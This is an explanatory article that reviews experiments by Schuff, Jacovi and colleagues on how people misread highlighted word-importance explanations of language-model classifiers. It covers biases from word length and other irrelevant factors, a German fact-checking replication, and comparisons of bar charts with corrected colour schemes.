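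Both studies recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people's opinions may influence their answers more than they would elsewhere. González and colleagues cite research in which time pressure made people rely more on prior beliefs, and workers paid per task have a reason to hurry. A doctor or loan officer with more time might follow the colours more closely, but might also have stronger opinions about what should matter.

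### Very pale words that look uncoloured

Some participants treated a very pale background as no background. One rated the full stop in "Would do business with them again ." a 1, because it had "no color code around it at all". Another gave a 1 to the surname in "David Bundren is the Tire GooRoo ." and commented, "It probably didn't even notice the last name".

Because the scores were random, practically none was exactly zero, but a score of 0.02 produces a background almost indistinguishable from white. It is quite reasonable to rate such a word 1, but wrong to conclude that the model ignored it. Someone checking whether a hiring model uses applicants' surnames would want to know about a small influence, especially if it appears in thousands of decisions. A developer could print the scores next to the words, or give every score above zero a visible minimum tint.

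### Factors with no detectable effect

The curves for word frequency and word position were flat. There was also no significant effect of capitalization (F = 1.84, p = 0.16) or of grammatical role, such as whether a word is the subject or the object (F = 1.17, p = 0.24).

The result for word position does not support the idea that people pay more attention to the middle of a sentence. But the sentences had at most 11 words and punctuation marks, so participants could take in a whole sentence at a glance. Grammatical role had 36 categories, and some were probably too rare in 150 short reviews for the analysis to detect a difference. All three factors had significant effects in the German study, and capitalization and grammatical role also did in Jacovi and colleagues' later data, so the English results do not show that these factors never matter.

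Word frequency also matters, despite its flat curve. It interacted with word length, colour (p = 0.0004) and display index (p = 0.0001). A factor can have an average effect close to zero because it raises ratings for some words and lowers them for others. In total, 11 of the 28 pairs of numerical factors interacted significantly, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. Statements such as "longer words get higher ratings" therefore describe averages and may not hold for a particular word.

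### How large the biases are

With more than 7,000 ratings, even effects too small to matter can be statistically significant. F and p don't measure how far a factor moves the ratings. Schuff and colleagues don't convert their effects into rating points, but their published curves allow a rough estimate.

The vertical axes of these plots show the hidden scale. The labels for colour run from 0 to 10. For each of the other five significant factors, they span only 0.8 units, from 5.2 to 6.0 or from 5.4 to 6.2, and the axis also has to fit the shaded uncertainty bands. These factors can therefore hardly change the hidden value by more than about one unit, compared with about ten for colour.

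The cut points are about two units apart, so a one-unit change in the hidden value shifts the rating by about half a point. Moving the hidden value from 4 to 5 raises the average rating from about 3.9 to 4.4, and moving it from 0 to 10 raises the average from about 2.0 to 6.6. A bias can also be expressed as the change in colour that would have the same effect. If the full range of scores covers about ten units, a bias of one unit has the same effect as changing the score by about 0.1. This figure is an average, because the curve for colour is not straight.

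A bias of that size will rarely make a pale word seem more important than a deep red one, but it could change the order of two words with similar colours. In a six-word sentence with random scores, words next to each other in the ranking have scores 0.14 apart on average, so some pairs will be close enough for their order to change. Biases can also add up, so four factors that each contributed half a unit in the same direction would together equal about one rating point.

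The random error in individual answers is larger than any of these biases. The logistic error has a standard deviation of about 1.8 units, which is close to a full rating point, so one person's rating of one word is unreliable. Averaging many answers tends to cancel random error but does not remove bias. If a company asked a thousand customers which words its model relied on, the average rating would still be slightly too high for words of about eight letters.

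Whether the biases matter thus depends on what people use the display for. If the scores are faithful, people can usually tell from the colours which word influenced the model most, but they are more likely to go wrong when comparing words with similar scores. Real displays may contain many such words. For example, if one word has a score of 1 and all the others lie between 0 and 0.2, a bias equivalent to 0.1 is half the range of the other scores.

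Schuff and colleagues write that people "often mis-interpret" such explanations. Their data show that irrelevant factors systematically influence the ratings, but "often" is harder to justify. There is no correct rating for each word, so nobody can count the misreadings among the 7,442 answers. The curves also suggest that most of the systematic variation between words came from the colour rather than the irrelevant factors.

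## The German repetition with a fact-checking task

The English results came from short reviews and a model that supposedly classified sentiment, so the biases might have been specific to that setting. Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German, with a model that supposedly checked facts. Colour again had by far the strongest effect, and word length, sentence length and display index again influenced the ratings. Saliency rank no longer influenced them, but word position, capitalization and grammatical role now did. Much else changed along with the language, so we cannot attribute any of these differences to German.

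### Longer sentences and fewer participants

The researchers recruited 25 German speakers from a pool covering Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Each person rated one word in each of 150 sentences, which gave 3,750 ratings, half as many as in the English study. The interface had the same red backgrounds, random scores and seven-point question.

The sentences came from a treebank of 1,000 news and Wikipedia sentences. According to Universal Dependencies' *UD German PUD*, 750 of them were originally English, and only some of the other 250 were originally German. The German translations were not done by professional translators. Participants therefore probably read mostly translated German, which may sound less natural than ordinary German prose.

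One sentence says that thunderstorms are rare in a city, and another that more than 500 hydroelectric plants use water from the rivers. Some sentences have 18 tokens, while the English reviews have at most 11.

The new task also required participants to guess which words a fact-checking model might rely on. Most people have an idea of which words make a review positive, but the wording of a sentence about hydroelectric plants rarely shows whether it is true. Other sentences are hardly factual claims at all, such as one about a customer who can strengthen the demand for change.

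The researchers analysed the ratings with the same kind of ordinal GAMM, but without sentiment as a factor. They also kept words of 20 or more characters, which they had removed from the English data.

### Which effects recurred

The table compares the p-values with those from a third experiment. In that experiment, Jacovi and colleagues showed 64 English speakers Wikipedia sentences with random scores and described a model that separates facts from non-facts.

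| Factor | English reviews, sentiment | German news and Wikipedia, facts | English Wikipedia, facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance score (colour) | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Word length | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Display index | 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Sentence length | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.43 |
| Saliency rank | < 0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Word position | 0.79 | 0.0002 | 0.18 |
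| Capitalization | 0.16 | 0.0005 | 0.042 |
| Grammatical role | 0.24 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Word frequency | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

Word length and display index are the only irrelevant factors with significant effects in all three columns. This is good evidence that neither effect depends on one language or task. Sentence length affected ratings similarly in German and in the English reviews, but not in the English Wikipedia sentences.

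The German biases may be larger than the English ones, but the plots are not enough to tell. For the irrelevant numerical factors, the axis labels span 2 to 2.5 units of the hidden scale in the German plots and 0.8 in the English ones, while the labels for colour span about ten units in both. However, the axes also have to fit the uncertainty bands, which are probably wider in the German plots because they are based on half as many ratings.

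### Why the curves have different shapes

English ratings rose in nearly a straight line up to the 150th sentence, while German ratings levelled off about halfway through. Schuff and colleagues think longer sentences show people more coloured words, so people settle on a way of using the rating scale after fewer sentences. For example, if German sentences averaged 12 tokens and English ones 6, a German participant would have seen 900 coloured words by the 75th sentence, as many as an English participant by the 150th. The researchers expect the English curve to level off too, given enough sentences.

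The third experiment gives this idea some support. Its English sentences were also longer than the reviews, and its curve for display index is clearly not a straight line (3.04 effective degrees of freedom). But as in the English study, it remains unclear why people would need so long to adjust.

The curves for word length differ more. English ratings fell for words of more than about eight letters, while German ratings kept rising and levelled off at around 15. Schuff and colleagues point out that German words are longer overall and that German forms compounds differently. The 17-letter "Wasserkraftwerken" is one word with one score and one red box, while the English "hydroelectric power plants" is three words, each with its own score and box. Such long words are common in German and often carry the main content of a sentence, so German readers have less reason to rate them low.

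This explanation is plausible, but the two curves only partly overlap. The English plot ends before 15 letters, and the decline there may be due to a handful of unusual words. The German curve also supports, better than the English one, the theory that people respond to the size of the coloured box, though even the German ratings stopped rising while the boxes kept growing.

The effect of word length changed during the English experiment. This puzzling pattern did not recur in the German data, where the interaction between word length and display index was not significant (p = 0.20), which makes it more likely that the English result was a fluke.

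### Capital letters, numbers and dates

The analysis gives each kind of capitalization and each grammatical role a coefficient β, which it adds to the word's hidden value. The odds of a rating above *r* are:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{rating} > r)}{\Pr(\text{rating} \le r)} = e^{\mu - \alpha_r}$$

Adding β to μ therefore multiplies these odds by $e^\beta$ for every rating *r*. A capitalized first letter has a coefficient of 0.41 and multiplies the odds by 1.5. Full capitals have a coefficient of 1.91 and multiply them by nearly seven.

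The next table translates the coefficients into average ratings, using the German cut points of −1, 0.86, 2.42, 3.75, 5.53 and 7.67. The comparison word has an invented hidden value of 3.0, which gives an average rating of 3.9.

| Type of word | Compared with | Coefficient | Standard error | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully capitalized | lower case | 1.91 | 0.96 | 5.1 |
| First letter capitalized | lower case | 0.41 | 0.12 | 4.2 |
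| Temporal modifier, such as "today" | punctuation | 1.70 | 0.55 | 5.0 |
| Numeral, such as "one" | punctuation | 1.39 | 0.36 | 4.8 |
| Placeholder, such as "es" in "es gibt" ("there is") | punctuation | −1.01 | 0.46 | 3.3 |

The coefficient for full capitals is the largest but also the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 3.8. Fully capitalised words in the treebank include abbreviations such as "USA" and "BBC", so people may have responded to the country or organisation rather than to the capital letters.

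The effect of a capitalized first letter is smaller but more reliable. Schuff and colleagues suggest that it is easier to detect in German because German capitalizes all nouns. However, nouns also carry much of a sentence's content. The analysis accounts for grammatical role but not for whether a word is a noun, so part of the effect may come from what the words mean.

The coefficients for grammatical role look large partly because they compare words with punctuation, which people tend to dismiss. The subject of a sentence scores 0.44 above punctuation, so a numeral scores only about 0.94 above a subject. Of the 33 roles, only numerals would remain significant after a common correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.0001), though temporal modifiers come close (p = 0.0021).

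Schuff and colleagues argue that times, numbers and embedded clauses matter more for judging facts than for judging sentiment. This makes sense for times and numbers, since someone checking a claim would probably start with the date or figure. The evidence on embedded clauses is mixed. Verbs in relative clauses have a high coefficient (1.36), but verbs in other clauses attached to nouns have the lowest of all (−1.22).

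The participants' comments also suggest that people relied on their own opinions. Schuff's thesis prints eight comments from three people. One person rated a punctuation mark 2 and commented that the AI had rated the symbol too highly, so this person evidently saw the strong colour and overruled it. Another gave a verb a 5 because the verb gives the sentence its meaning, without mentioning the colour. These comments show that some people rated how much a word ought to matter, but three people are too few to show how common this was.

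### Why the effect of saliency rank may have disappeared

Saliency rank had no effect on its own in German, although it interacted with colour (p = 0.014). The longer sentences may explain this better than the language does. With random scores, the correlation between a word's score and its rank in a sentence of *n* words, ignoring the sign, is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n+1}}$$

The correlation between score and rank is 0.85 for six words and 0.94 for fifteen. The share of the variation in rank that does not follow the score linearly is 2/(*n* + 1) for *n* words, which falls from 29% to 12.5%. The German analysis therefore had much less information for separating the effects of score and rank, and it also had fewer ratings. Participants may still have compared the colours within a sentence as much as in the English study.

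The English Wikipedia data fit this explanation. Saliency rank had no significant effect there when the scores were random, but it did when Jacovi and colleagues used SHAP scores (p = 0.002). SHAP scores are not spread evenly from 0 to 1, so words with nearly the same score can have quite different ranks.

### Separating German from everything else

Besides language, the German and English experiments differed in task, text type, sentence length and number of participants. They also drew participants from different pools, and most of the German text was translated. These differences make the effects found in both experiments more convincing, but they also make it hard to tell why other effects appeared in only one.

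The third experiment combined English with a fact-checking task. Capitalization and grammatical role affected the ratings there too, so neither effect requires German. The evidence for capitalization is weak, however. Its effect was not significant with SHAP scores (p = 0.71), although Jacovi and colleagues list it among the results they reproduced with both kinds of scores.

Word position is the best candidate for an effect specific to German, but this comparison is unfair too. Jacovi and colleagues needed a neighbour on each side of every rated word, so they left out ratings of the first and last words. If position matters most at the ends of a sentence, they could easily have missed its effect.

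Finding a significant effect in one experiment but not in another does not prove that the effects differ, because the smaller experiment may have missed an effect of the same size. To check for a difference, researchers would have to analyse both datasets together and test whether the curves differ.

A better experiment could use Universal Dependencies' *UD English PUD*, which contains the same 1,000 sentences in English, in the same order. Researchers could show one group the English versions and another the German ones, with the same instructions and fact-checking task. They would keep a pair only if both versions passed the filters for repeated and split words. For example, they would remove a German sentence containing "im", which the treebank splits into "in" and "dem", along with its English version.

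The task would also be easy to vary. Participants never see a prediction and the scores are random, so researchers could tell half of each language group that the model checks facts and the other half that it classifies sentiment. All four groups would see the same content, and researchers could estimate the effects of language and task separately. Testing the effect of text type would require a second set of parallel sentences, such as reviews with careful translations.

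The groups should also be larger and come from the same recruitment platform. Suppose people's sensitivity to word length varies with a standard deviation of 1, in any unit. The difference between the averages of groups of 25 and 50 people then has a standard error of about 0.24, even if researchers measure each person perfectly, so collecting more ratings per person cannot bring it below that. With 100 people in each group, it falls to 0.14.

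Even with parallel sentences, some differences between the languages would remain. German compounds have no single English counterpart, so researchers could directly compare only words that match one to one. To test whether capital letters matter, they could show another German group the same sentences with lower-case nouns. If "stadt" ("city") received lower ratings than "Stadt" highlighted in the same shade, the capital letter would be responsible. Researchers should also include more sentences originally written in German, because the existing collection mostly shows how people read translations.

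### Evidence from other languages

Studies of word importance in other languages often do not measure how people read highlighting. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) compares explanations that language models gave in English with explanations in the language of the input, including Hindi and Bengali. For one model, explaining Bengali inputs in English raised the agreement between the words it cited as evidence and a reference selection from 0.375 to 0.507. For Hindi inputs, the switch to English lowered a measure of how much the model relied on the cited words from 0.719 to 0.461. An explanation in English may therefore look more sensible while being less faithful, but these scores do not measure how a Hindi speaker would read it.

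Eye-tracking research is more relevant to the effect of word length. *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance* (Morger, Brandl and colleagues, 2022) compared how much attention people gave each word when reading in German, Dutch, English and Russian with importance scores from language models. The two correlated strongly in all four languages, and relative importance also correlated strongly with word length. These readers were not judging highlighted words, so the result cannot confirm the bias in the ratings, but it does make it more plausible that people favour longer words even without a larger red box.

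## Highlighting against bar charts and corrected colours

If longer words get higher ratings because they have larger red boxes, a display without the boxes should remove the effect. Schuff and colleagues tested this in the third experiment of their 2022 paper by comparing ordinary highlighting with bar charts and with highlighting whose colours they had adjusted to counteract the biases from their English study. With bar charts, word length no longer had a detectable effect, but saliency rank and word frequency still did. The adjusted colours worked less well, and ratings with them depended on several factors that the adjustment should have neutralised.

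### The same people in three formats

The researchers recruited 60 people who had not taken part before and drew another 150 sentences from the same pool of short reviews. Each participant rated one word per sentence, which gave 9,000 ratings. Each person saw 50 sentences with ordinary highlighting, 50 with corrected highlighting and 50 with bar charts.

The researchers balanced the order of the formats across participants. Three formats can come in six orders, so an exact balance would put ten people in each order, and 20 people would see any given sentence in any given format. Everyone used all three formats, so a generous rater raised the ratings of all three rather than just one. The drawback is that people carry habits from one format to the next, so someone who has just rated 50 bar charts may judge colours differently from someone who starts with colours.

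Everyone saw the sentences in the same order, so that any effect of the order would be the same for each format. Unlike in the first English study, a rise in ratings over time could therefore be due to which sentences came later. It is also hard to separate practice with the task from practice with a format, since a participant might see their first bar chart on screen 101.

This time the scores came from a real sentiment classifier, so a word had the same score for every participant. The researchers computed the scores with integrated gradients, approximating the integral with 30 steps, near the low end of the usual range. If the sentences averaged six words, the experiment contained only about 900 combinations of word and score, while the first study drew a new random score for each of its 7,500 ratings. Real scores make the experiment more realistic, but they also tie a word's score to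 its length and meaning.

The researchers again fitted an ordinal GAMM, with a separate curve for each factor in each format. Word length, for example, had one curve for ordinary highlighting, one for corrected highlighting and one for bars. The model also included a constant for each format, in case people gave higher ratings overall in one of them.

### Why bars might be easier to read

Each bar in this experiment is drawn in an area that runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, so a viewer can judge one word without looking at the others. Highlighting runs from white to pure red, but pure red may not appear anywhere on the screen. Schuff and colleagues hoped that visible end points would stop people from judging words relative to each other. They also pointed out that bars give every word the same drawing space, so "disgusting" and "ok" get equal bars when their scores are equal.

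Colour could offer these advantages too. A legend showing the full range from white to red would give highlighting visible end points, and a row of equal-sized coloured squares above the words would remove the differences in area. The experiment included neither, so it cannot show which property of the bars caused any change in the ratings.

Research on graphical perception, which measures how accurately people read quantities from charts, gives another reason to expect bars to do well. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, found that people made smaller errors when judging position and length than when judging angle or area. Their ranking of visual features puts colour last. According to *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), a critique of this research tradition, Heer and Bostock later repeated the experiments on Mechanical Turk and largely confirmed the ranking. Designers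 still learn it, for example in the slides for the University of Washington's *CSE442 Perception*, which list position and length near the top and colour hue, saturation and density at the bottom.

The classic experiments provide less evidence about colour than its place in the ranking suggests. Cleveland and McGill's follow-up, *An experiment in graphical perception*, tested two kinds of position judgement and one each of length, angle, slope and area, but none of colour.

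Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did measure saturation in *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*. They showed 105 online participants single marks, such as a line or a coloured square, and asked them to estimate each mark's value as a percentage of the maximum. People were more accurate overall with position and length, but this advantage depended on having a fixed starting point. They were better at judging a point's distance from one end of a line than the length of a line that grew in both directions from its middle (p = 0.009). They tended to overestimate the centred lines, especially the short ones. Bars for word importance all grow from the same bottom edge, so they resemble the easier task.

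Lee and colleagues caution that the frame around their marks helped people judge positions and lengths more than colours. This complicates a comparison of chart types, but it matters less here because the frame around a word's bar is part of the format. The colour scale is a bigger obstacle to applying their result. It ran from grey to red, while Schuff and colleagues' highlighting runs from white to red and so gets darker as well as more saturated. People may read the white-to-red scale better or worse than the grey-to-red one.

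Other experiments suggest that no ranking holds for every task or every person. In *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels* (2021), participants had to reproduce the values of several marks, and the classic ranking did not hold. As the number of marks grew, it mattered more than the visual feature that encoded the values, probably because people could not remember them all. Someone trying to remember ten words' scores may therefore gain little from bars. *The Risks of Ranking* repeated Cleveland and McGill's comparison task to study individual differences, and argues that a ranking for the average person hides how much people differ in which kinds of chart they read well.

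No format can fix every distortion. A participant can read a bar's height correctly and still rate a full stop 3 because they don't believe a model would use punctuation. Bars should therefore reduce distortions caused by how people see colours, but have much less effect on those caused by people's own opinions.

### How the colour correction works

The corrected highlighting looks like ordinary highlighting, but a program has made words redder if people are likely to underrate them and paler if people are likely to overrate them. The program predicts this with the GAMM from the first English study, which estimates a word's perceived importance on a hidden scale from its score and other properties.

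Let *s* be a word's score and *x* a list of everything else the GAMM considers, such as the word's length, its sentiment and the length of its sentence. The GAMM predicts the perceived importance *p* = *u*(*s*, *x*). It can also predict how important the same score would seem in a reference context, $p_{\text{ref}} = u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$. The bias is the difference:

$$b = p - p_{\text{ref}}$$

People will probably overrate a word compared with the reference if its *b* is positive, and underrate it if its *b* is negative. The correction is meant to make words with the same score seem equally important, whatever their length or position. It cannot target true importance, because no rating is right or wrong in itself.

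The GAMM's predictions also depend on the rater and the sentence, and these effects are unknown for a new user with a new text. Schuff and colleagues therefore averaged each prediction over all 7,500 combinations of the 50 original participants and 150 original sentences.

To choose the reference context, they drew 10,001 random combinations of properties, predicted how important a score of 0.5 would seem in each, and took the combination with the median prediction. They chose the median to keep the colour changes small. If words seemed unusually important in the reference context, nearly every real word would look underrated by comparison, and the program would redden the whole text.

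The resulting combination describes a very odd word, with 24.6 letters and a strongly negative sentiment. It is among the reddest words in a sentence of 4.1 words and appears at about the 130th place in the experiment. Schuff and colleagues reply that the reference only has to be neutral, not realistic. But they sampled evenly from the whole range of each property, so the median reflects all possible words rather than those in real reviews, which are mostly short and mild. They had also removed words of 20 or more letters before fitting the GAMM, so its prediction for a word of 24.6 letters is an extrapolation. The reference may therefore be less neutral than intended.

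Once it has a reference, the program goes through the sentence word by word, and repeats this for a fixed number of passes *n*. For each word it calculates *b*, using the current corrected score for *p* and the original score for $p_{\text{ref}}$, and then updates the corrected score. On pass *k* the rule is:

$$s \leftarrow s - \alpha\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{n}\right)^2 \operatorname{sgn}(b)$$

Here α is the size of the first step, and sgn(*b*) is 1 if the bias is positive and −1 if it is negative. The bias affects the direction of each step but not its size. With 100 passes, the steps shrink to a quarter of α by pass 51 and to a ten-thousandth of α by the last pass. If a step would take the score below 0 or above 1, the program stops the score at that limit.

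As an invented example, suppose a word has a score of 0.5 and the GAMM predicts a perceived importance of 4.4, compared with 5.0 in the reference context. The bias *b* is −0.6. If 0.1 of score is worth about one unit of perceived importance, the word needs a score of 0.56. With α = 0.02, the first four passes raise the score to 0.520, 0.540, 0.559 and 0.578. The last value is too high, so *b* turns positive and the fifth pass lowers the score to 0.559. The score keeps moving back and forth around 0.56 in ever smaller steps until the passes run out. The steps have to shrink because with a constant step of 0.025, for example, the score would keep jumping between 0.55 and 0.575.

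The program needs many passes because saliency rank is one of the properties in *x*. Making one word redder can lower another word's rank, which changes how important that second word will seem.

One of the researchers' examples is the short review "many thanks 2scompany ...". The GAMM predicts that people will overrate "thanks" and underrate everything else, especially the dots. In 100 passes, the program makes "thanks" paler and the other three items redder, which removes nearly all of the predicted bias.

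A corrected display no longer shows the scores directly, since two words with the same score can have different shades. This is fine if the viewer has the average biases of the original 50 participants, but someone who reads colours without bias would overrate the dots because their red is too strong. Schuff and colleagues suspect that biases due to people's own opinions vary between individuals, and suggest that future versions learn each user's rating habits during use.

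By the GAMM's own predictions, the correction removed 94.9% of the bias for "Great people!", 100% for "Horrible service ." and 84.3% for "I remain unhappy .", the paper's main examples. The appendix includes a lower figure of 76.3% for the one-word review "Rubbish". Because the program changes the colours until the GAMM predicts little bias, these percentages show that the procedure works as designed. Only new ratings can show whether people read the corrected colours more accurately.

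### How people rated the three displays

The table gives the p-value for each factor in each format. Each format received about 3,000 ratings, less than half the number in the first English study, so a high p-value here is weak evidence that a factor has no effect.

| Factor | Ordinary highlighting | Corrected highlighting | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance score | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
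| Word length | < 0.0001 | 0.021 | 0.38 |
| Display index | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.025 |
| Sentence length | 0.23 | < 0.0001 | 0.90 |
| Word frequency | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Sentiment of the word | 0.063 | 0.0020 | 0.051 |
| Saliency rank | 0.0002 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Word position | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.017 |
| Capitalization | 0.43 | 0.025 | 0.45 |
| Grammatical role | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

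Apart from the importance score, the table contains 27 tests, and chance alone would produce one or two p-values below 0.05. The four values between 0.01 and 0.05 are therefore weak evidence on their own.

When ordinary highlighting showed real scores, word length again affected the ratings, so this bias does not depend on the scores being random. Saliency rank also affected the ratings, as it had in the first English study. Sentence length and display index had affected the ratings in that study but did not here.

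For the first time, word frequency had a significant effect of its own, and this was true in all three formats. Because the effect appeared with bars as well as colours, it is unlikely to come from the way people see colours. People may have opinions about how much common words such as "the" should matter. Another possibility is that a classifier probably gives such words low scores, so if the analysis gets the effect of the score slightly wrong, some of the error could show up as an effect of frequency. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because frequent words always appeared with the scores the classifier gave them.

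People's response to colour also varied from one sentence to another this time (p < 0.0001), whereas no such variation was detectable in the first study. This is probably because all participants now saw the same scores for a given sentence, so its peculiarities no longer averaged out.

With bar charts, the curve for word length was flat (0.0009 effective degrees of freedom). A belief that long words carry more meaning should affect ratings of bars too, so the flat curve suggests that word length affects ratings of highlighted text because longer words get larger red boxes. Longer words with real scores might still differ from shorter ones in ways the analysis missed.

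Bars also lowered the ratings overall by 0.60 units on the hidden scale (standard error 0.16). In this experiment, the cut points between the seven answers were −1, 0.95, 2.37, 3.67, 5.06 and 6.83. A word with a hidden value of 3.0 under ordinary highlighting would get an average rating of 4.0, and the same word shown as a bar would get 3.6. Without a right answer, we cannot say which format is better. But because of this difference, a company should not compare ratings from one format with ratings from the other.

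The relationship between scores and ratings was otherwise similar for bars and ordinary highlighting, which Schuff and colleagues find remarkable given how different the displays are. Graphical perception experiments mostly measure how far people's estimates are from the truth, and this experiment was not designed to do that. It could therefore have missed the clearer advantage we might expect for bars if length is much easier to read than colour. The analysis also assumes the same amount of random error in each format, so it does not directly show whether people's answers were more consistent with bars.

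Schuff and colleagues expected bars to remove the effect of saliency rank as well, because a viewer can compare each bar with the top and bottom of its frame, but the effect remained. The evidence for it was stronger with bars (F = 6.58) than with ordinary highlighting (F = 2.09), though this does not mean that the effect was larger. In hindsight this isn't very surprising, because bars in a row are easy to compare with each other. A viewer who sees a bar of 0.6 next to one of 0.9 will probably notice that the first is shorter before checking it against the frame.

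One result does suggest that the visible end points helped. Ratings of ordinary highlighting depended on the order in which people had seen the formats (p = 0.0044), as did ratings of corrected highlighting (p < 0.0001), but ratings of bars did not detectably depend on it (p = 0.56). Perhaps people judge a shade of red partly by the displays they have already seen, and need to do this less when the scale is on the screen. This is weak evidence, because there were only about ten people per order.

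**Corrected highlighting.** The correction raised ratings by 1.11 units (standard error 0.25), about twice as much as bar charts lowered them. The word with an average rating of 4.0 under ordinary highlighting would get about 4.8 with the correction. The increase was mostly among words with low scores. We would expect this if the reference context was not neutral and the program treated most ordinary words as underrated.

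The curve for display index was flat, which Schuff and colleagues count as a success for the correction. The reference context comes from late in the experiment, when ratings in the first study were higher, so the program would have strengthened the colours of early sentences to compensate. But display index also had no significant effect on ordinary highlighting in this experiment (p = 0.26), so there may have been little bias to remove, and the success is hard to confirm.

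Word length still influenced the ratings, but the curve had a different shape. Schuff and colleagues describe the new effect as equally distorting, but the evidence for it is modest (p = 0.021). The evidence is stronger for sentence length (F = 22.4) and sentiment, which both had highly significant effects on ratings of the corrected colours but no significant effect with ordinary highlighting.

The likely cause is that the program corrected for biases that these participants had only weakly or not at all. In the first study, people gave lower ratings to words in long sentences, so the program makes those words redder. If the new participants did not have this bias, the extra red makes them rate these words higher. The first study also used random scores, spread evenly from white to red, and the biases it found may differ in size or shape when most words are pale.

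The ratings also followed the scores less closely after the correction. The test statistic for the importance score was 283 with ordinary highlighting and 321 with bars, but only 114 with corrected colours. The analysis presumably used the original scores rather than the adjusted ones, since otherwise people would have little reason to rate pale words higher in the corrected format. If so, the adjustments partly hid the information the display was supposed to convey.

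A more cautious correction might work better. It could adjust only for word length and use typical words from real reviews as the reference. Word length was the only irrelevant factor that affected ordinary highlighting in all three experiments. Researchers could fit the correction to one group's ratings of real scores and test it on another group.

### A flat curve next to a sloping one

It is tempting to conclude that bars reduce the effect of word length because the effect is significant with highlighting and not with bars. As with the English and German results, this may be true but does not follow. Suppose the effect of word length is 0.5 units with highlighting and 0.1 with bars, each with a standard error of 0.2. The first is significant (p = 0.01) and the second is not (p = 0.62). The difference between them is 0.4, and if the two estimates are independent, its standard error is:

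$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.28$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.16. In this invented example, we would have good evidence of a bias with highlighting but no good evidence that bar charts reduce it.

The GAMM's penalty on the slope makes the contrast look even sharper, because it can flatten a small bias with bars completely. An effective degrees of freedom of 0.0009 means only that there was too little evidence to draw a slope, not that the effect was precisely measured as zero.

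It is better to test the difference between the curves. Schuff and colleagues plot this difference in their appendix, subtracting the curve for ordinary highlighting from the curve for bars or corrected colours. They mark in red the regions where the difference is significant.

The difference plot for display index shows no significant difference between highlighting and bars at any point, so we don't know whether practice affects the two formats differently. Participants appear to have started with low ratings of highlighted words and raised them over time, while their ratings of bars started high and fell. The effect of display index was significant for bars (p = 0.025) and not for highlighting (p = 0.26), but these p-values alone don't show that bars introduce a learning effect that highlighting lacks.

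For word length, the researchers base their discussion on the flat curve, not the difference plot. The case for bars is still fairly good. The same people gave about the same number of ratings in each format, the effect of word length on highlighted words was very clear, and the researchers had a specific reason to expect that bars would remove it. An estimate of how much bars reduce the effect, with an uncertainty range, would strengthen the case. A developer could then see whether bars remove most of the bias or whether the data are also consistent with bars removing only half of it.

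In a later dissertation, Schuff calls bars the recommended format. This seems reasonable for a short sentence, since bars convey the scores about as well as colours do and probably avoid one known bias. The recommendation is weaker for longer texts, which the experiment did not test. A 300-word review would need 300 bars, and readers would have to look back and forth between the bars and the words. Highlighting keeps each score attached to its word. Coloured squares of equal size above the words would do this too, and might remove the effect of word length without giving up colour, but this would need testing.

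## How neighbouring words change the reading

Saliency rank influenced the ratings of bars as well as colours, so people seem to compare words with each other even when the display shows a fixed scale. Adjacent words are the easiest to compare. Jacovi and colleagues tested whether the colours of a word's two neighbours change how important it seems. They found effects in opposite directions, but different neighbours mattered with random scores than with SHAP scores, and most of the effects have weak statistical support.

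### How "New" could change the rating of "York"

The 64 participants with random scores and the 36 with SHAP scores each rated one word per sentence in 150 Wikipedia sentences, for a model that supposedly separated facts from non-facts. The researchers chose Wikipedia because its sentences contain many multi-word phrases, such as "Federal Communications Commission".

Their example is a sentence about a company headquartered in New York since 2013. If "York" has a medium pink background and "New" a deep red one, a participant might rate "York" higher than its colour warrants, because "New York" is one name and half of it is deep red. They might also rate it lower, because the pink looks pale next to the red.

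Jacovi and colleagues borrow two terms from psychology for these effects. Assimilation pulls a rating towards the neighbour's score, and contrast pushes it away. We might expect assimilation from "New", which is part of the same name, but hardly from "since" on the other side.

### Which word pairs form a chunk

To test this, the researchers grouped two adjacent words into a chunk if the pair passed both a grammatical test and a statistical test.

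For the grammatical test, a program draws each sentence as a tree, in which words join into small phrases and small phrases into larger ones. Two neighbours pass if they join at the lowest level. The statistical test uses φ², the square of the correlation between seeing one word first in a pair and seeing the other second:

$$\varphi^2 = \frac{(N n_{12} - n_1 n_2)^2}{n_1 (N - n_1)\, n_2 (N - n_2)}$$

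*N* is the number of adjacent word pairs in a large collection of text, $n_1$ is how many start with the first word, $n_2$ is how many end with the second, and $n_{12}$ is how many do both. In an invented example with a million pairs, "ice" comes first in 100, "hockey" comes second in 100, and 60 are "ice hockey", which gives a φ² of 0.36. If "of" comes first in 30,000 pairs, "the" comes second in 60,000, and 8,000 are "of the", that pair is far more common, but its φ² is only 0.02 because both words mostly appear without each other.

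The researchers calculated φ² from about seven million Wikipedia sentences and set the threshold at the 87.5th percentile. Both tests are necessary because "has been" has a high φ² but is not a phrase in the tree, while "the city" is a phrase but not a distinctive combination.

### Four surfaces instead of one curve

The analysis used an ordinal GAMM like the one in the 2022 study, with new terms for the neighbouring words. Each term is a surface over two numbers, the rated word's score and the difference between that score and the neighbour's. The four surfaces cover left and right neighbours, each inside and outside the rated word's chunk. In "New York since", a rating of "York" contributes to the surface for left neighbours inside the chunk, because of "New", and to the surface for right neighbours outside it, because of "since".

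A surface allows the neighbour's influence to vary with how red the rated word is. But parts of the surface correspond to displays that cannot exist, because scores cannot exceed 1. For example, a word with a score of 0.9 can have a neighbour that scores 0.9 lower, but not one that scores more than 0.1 higher.

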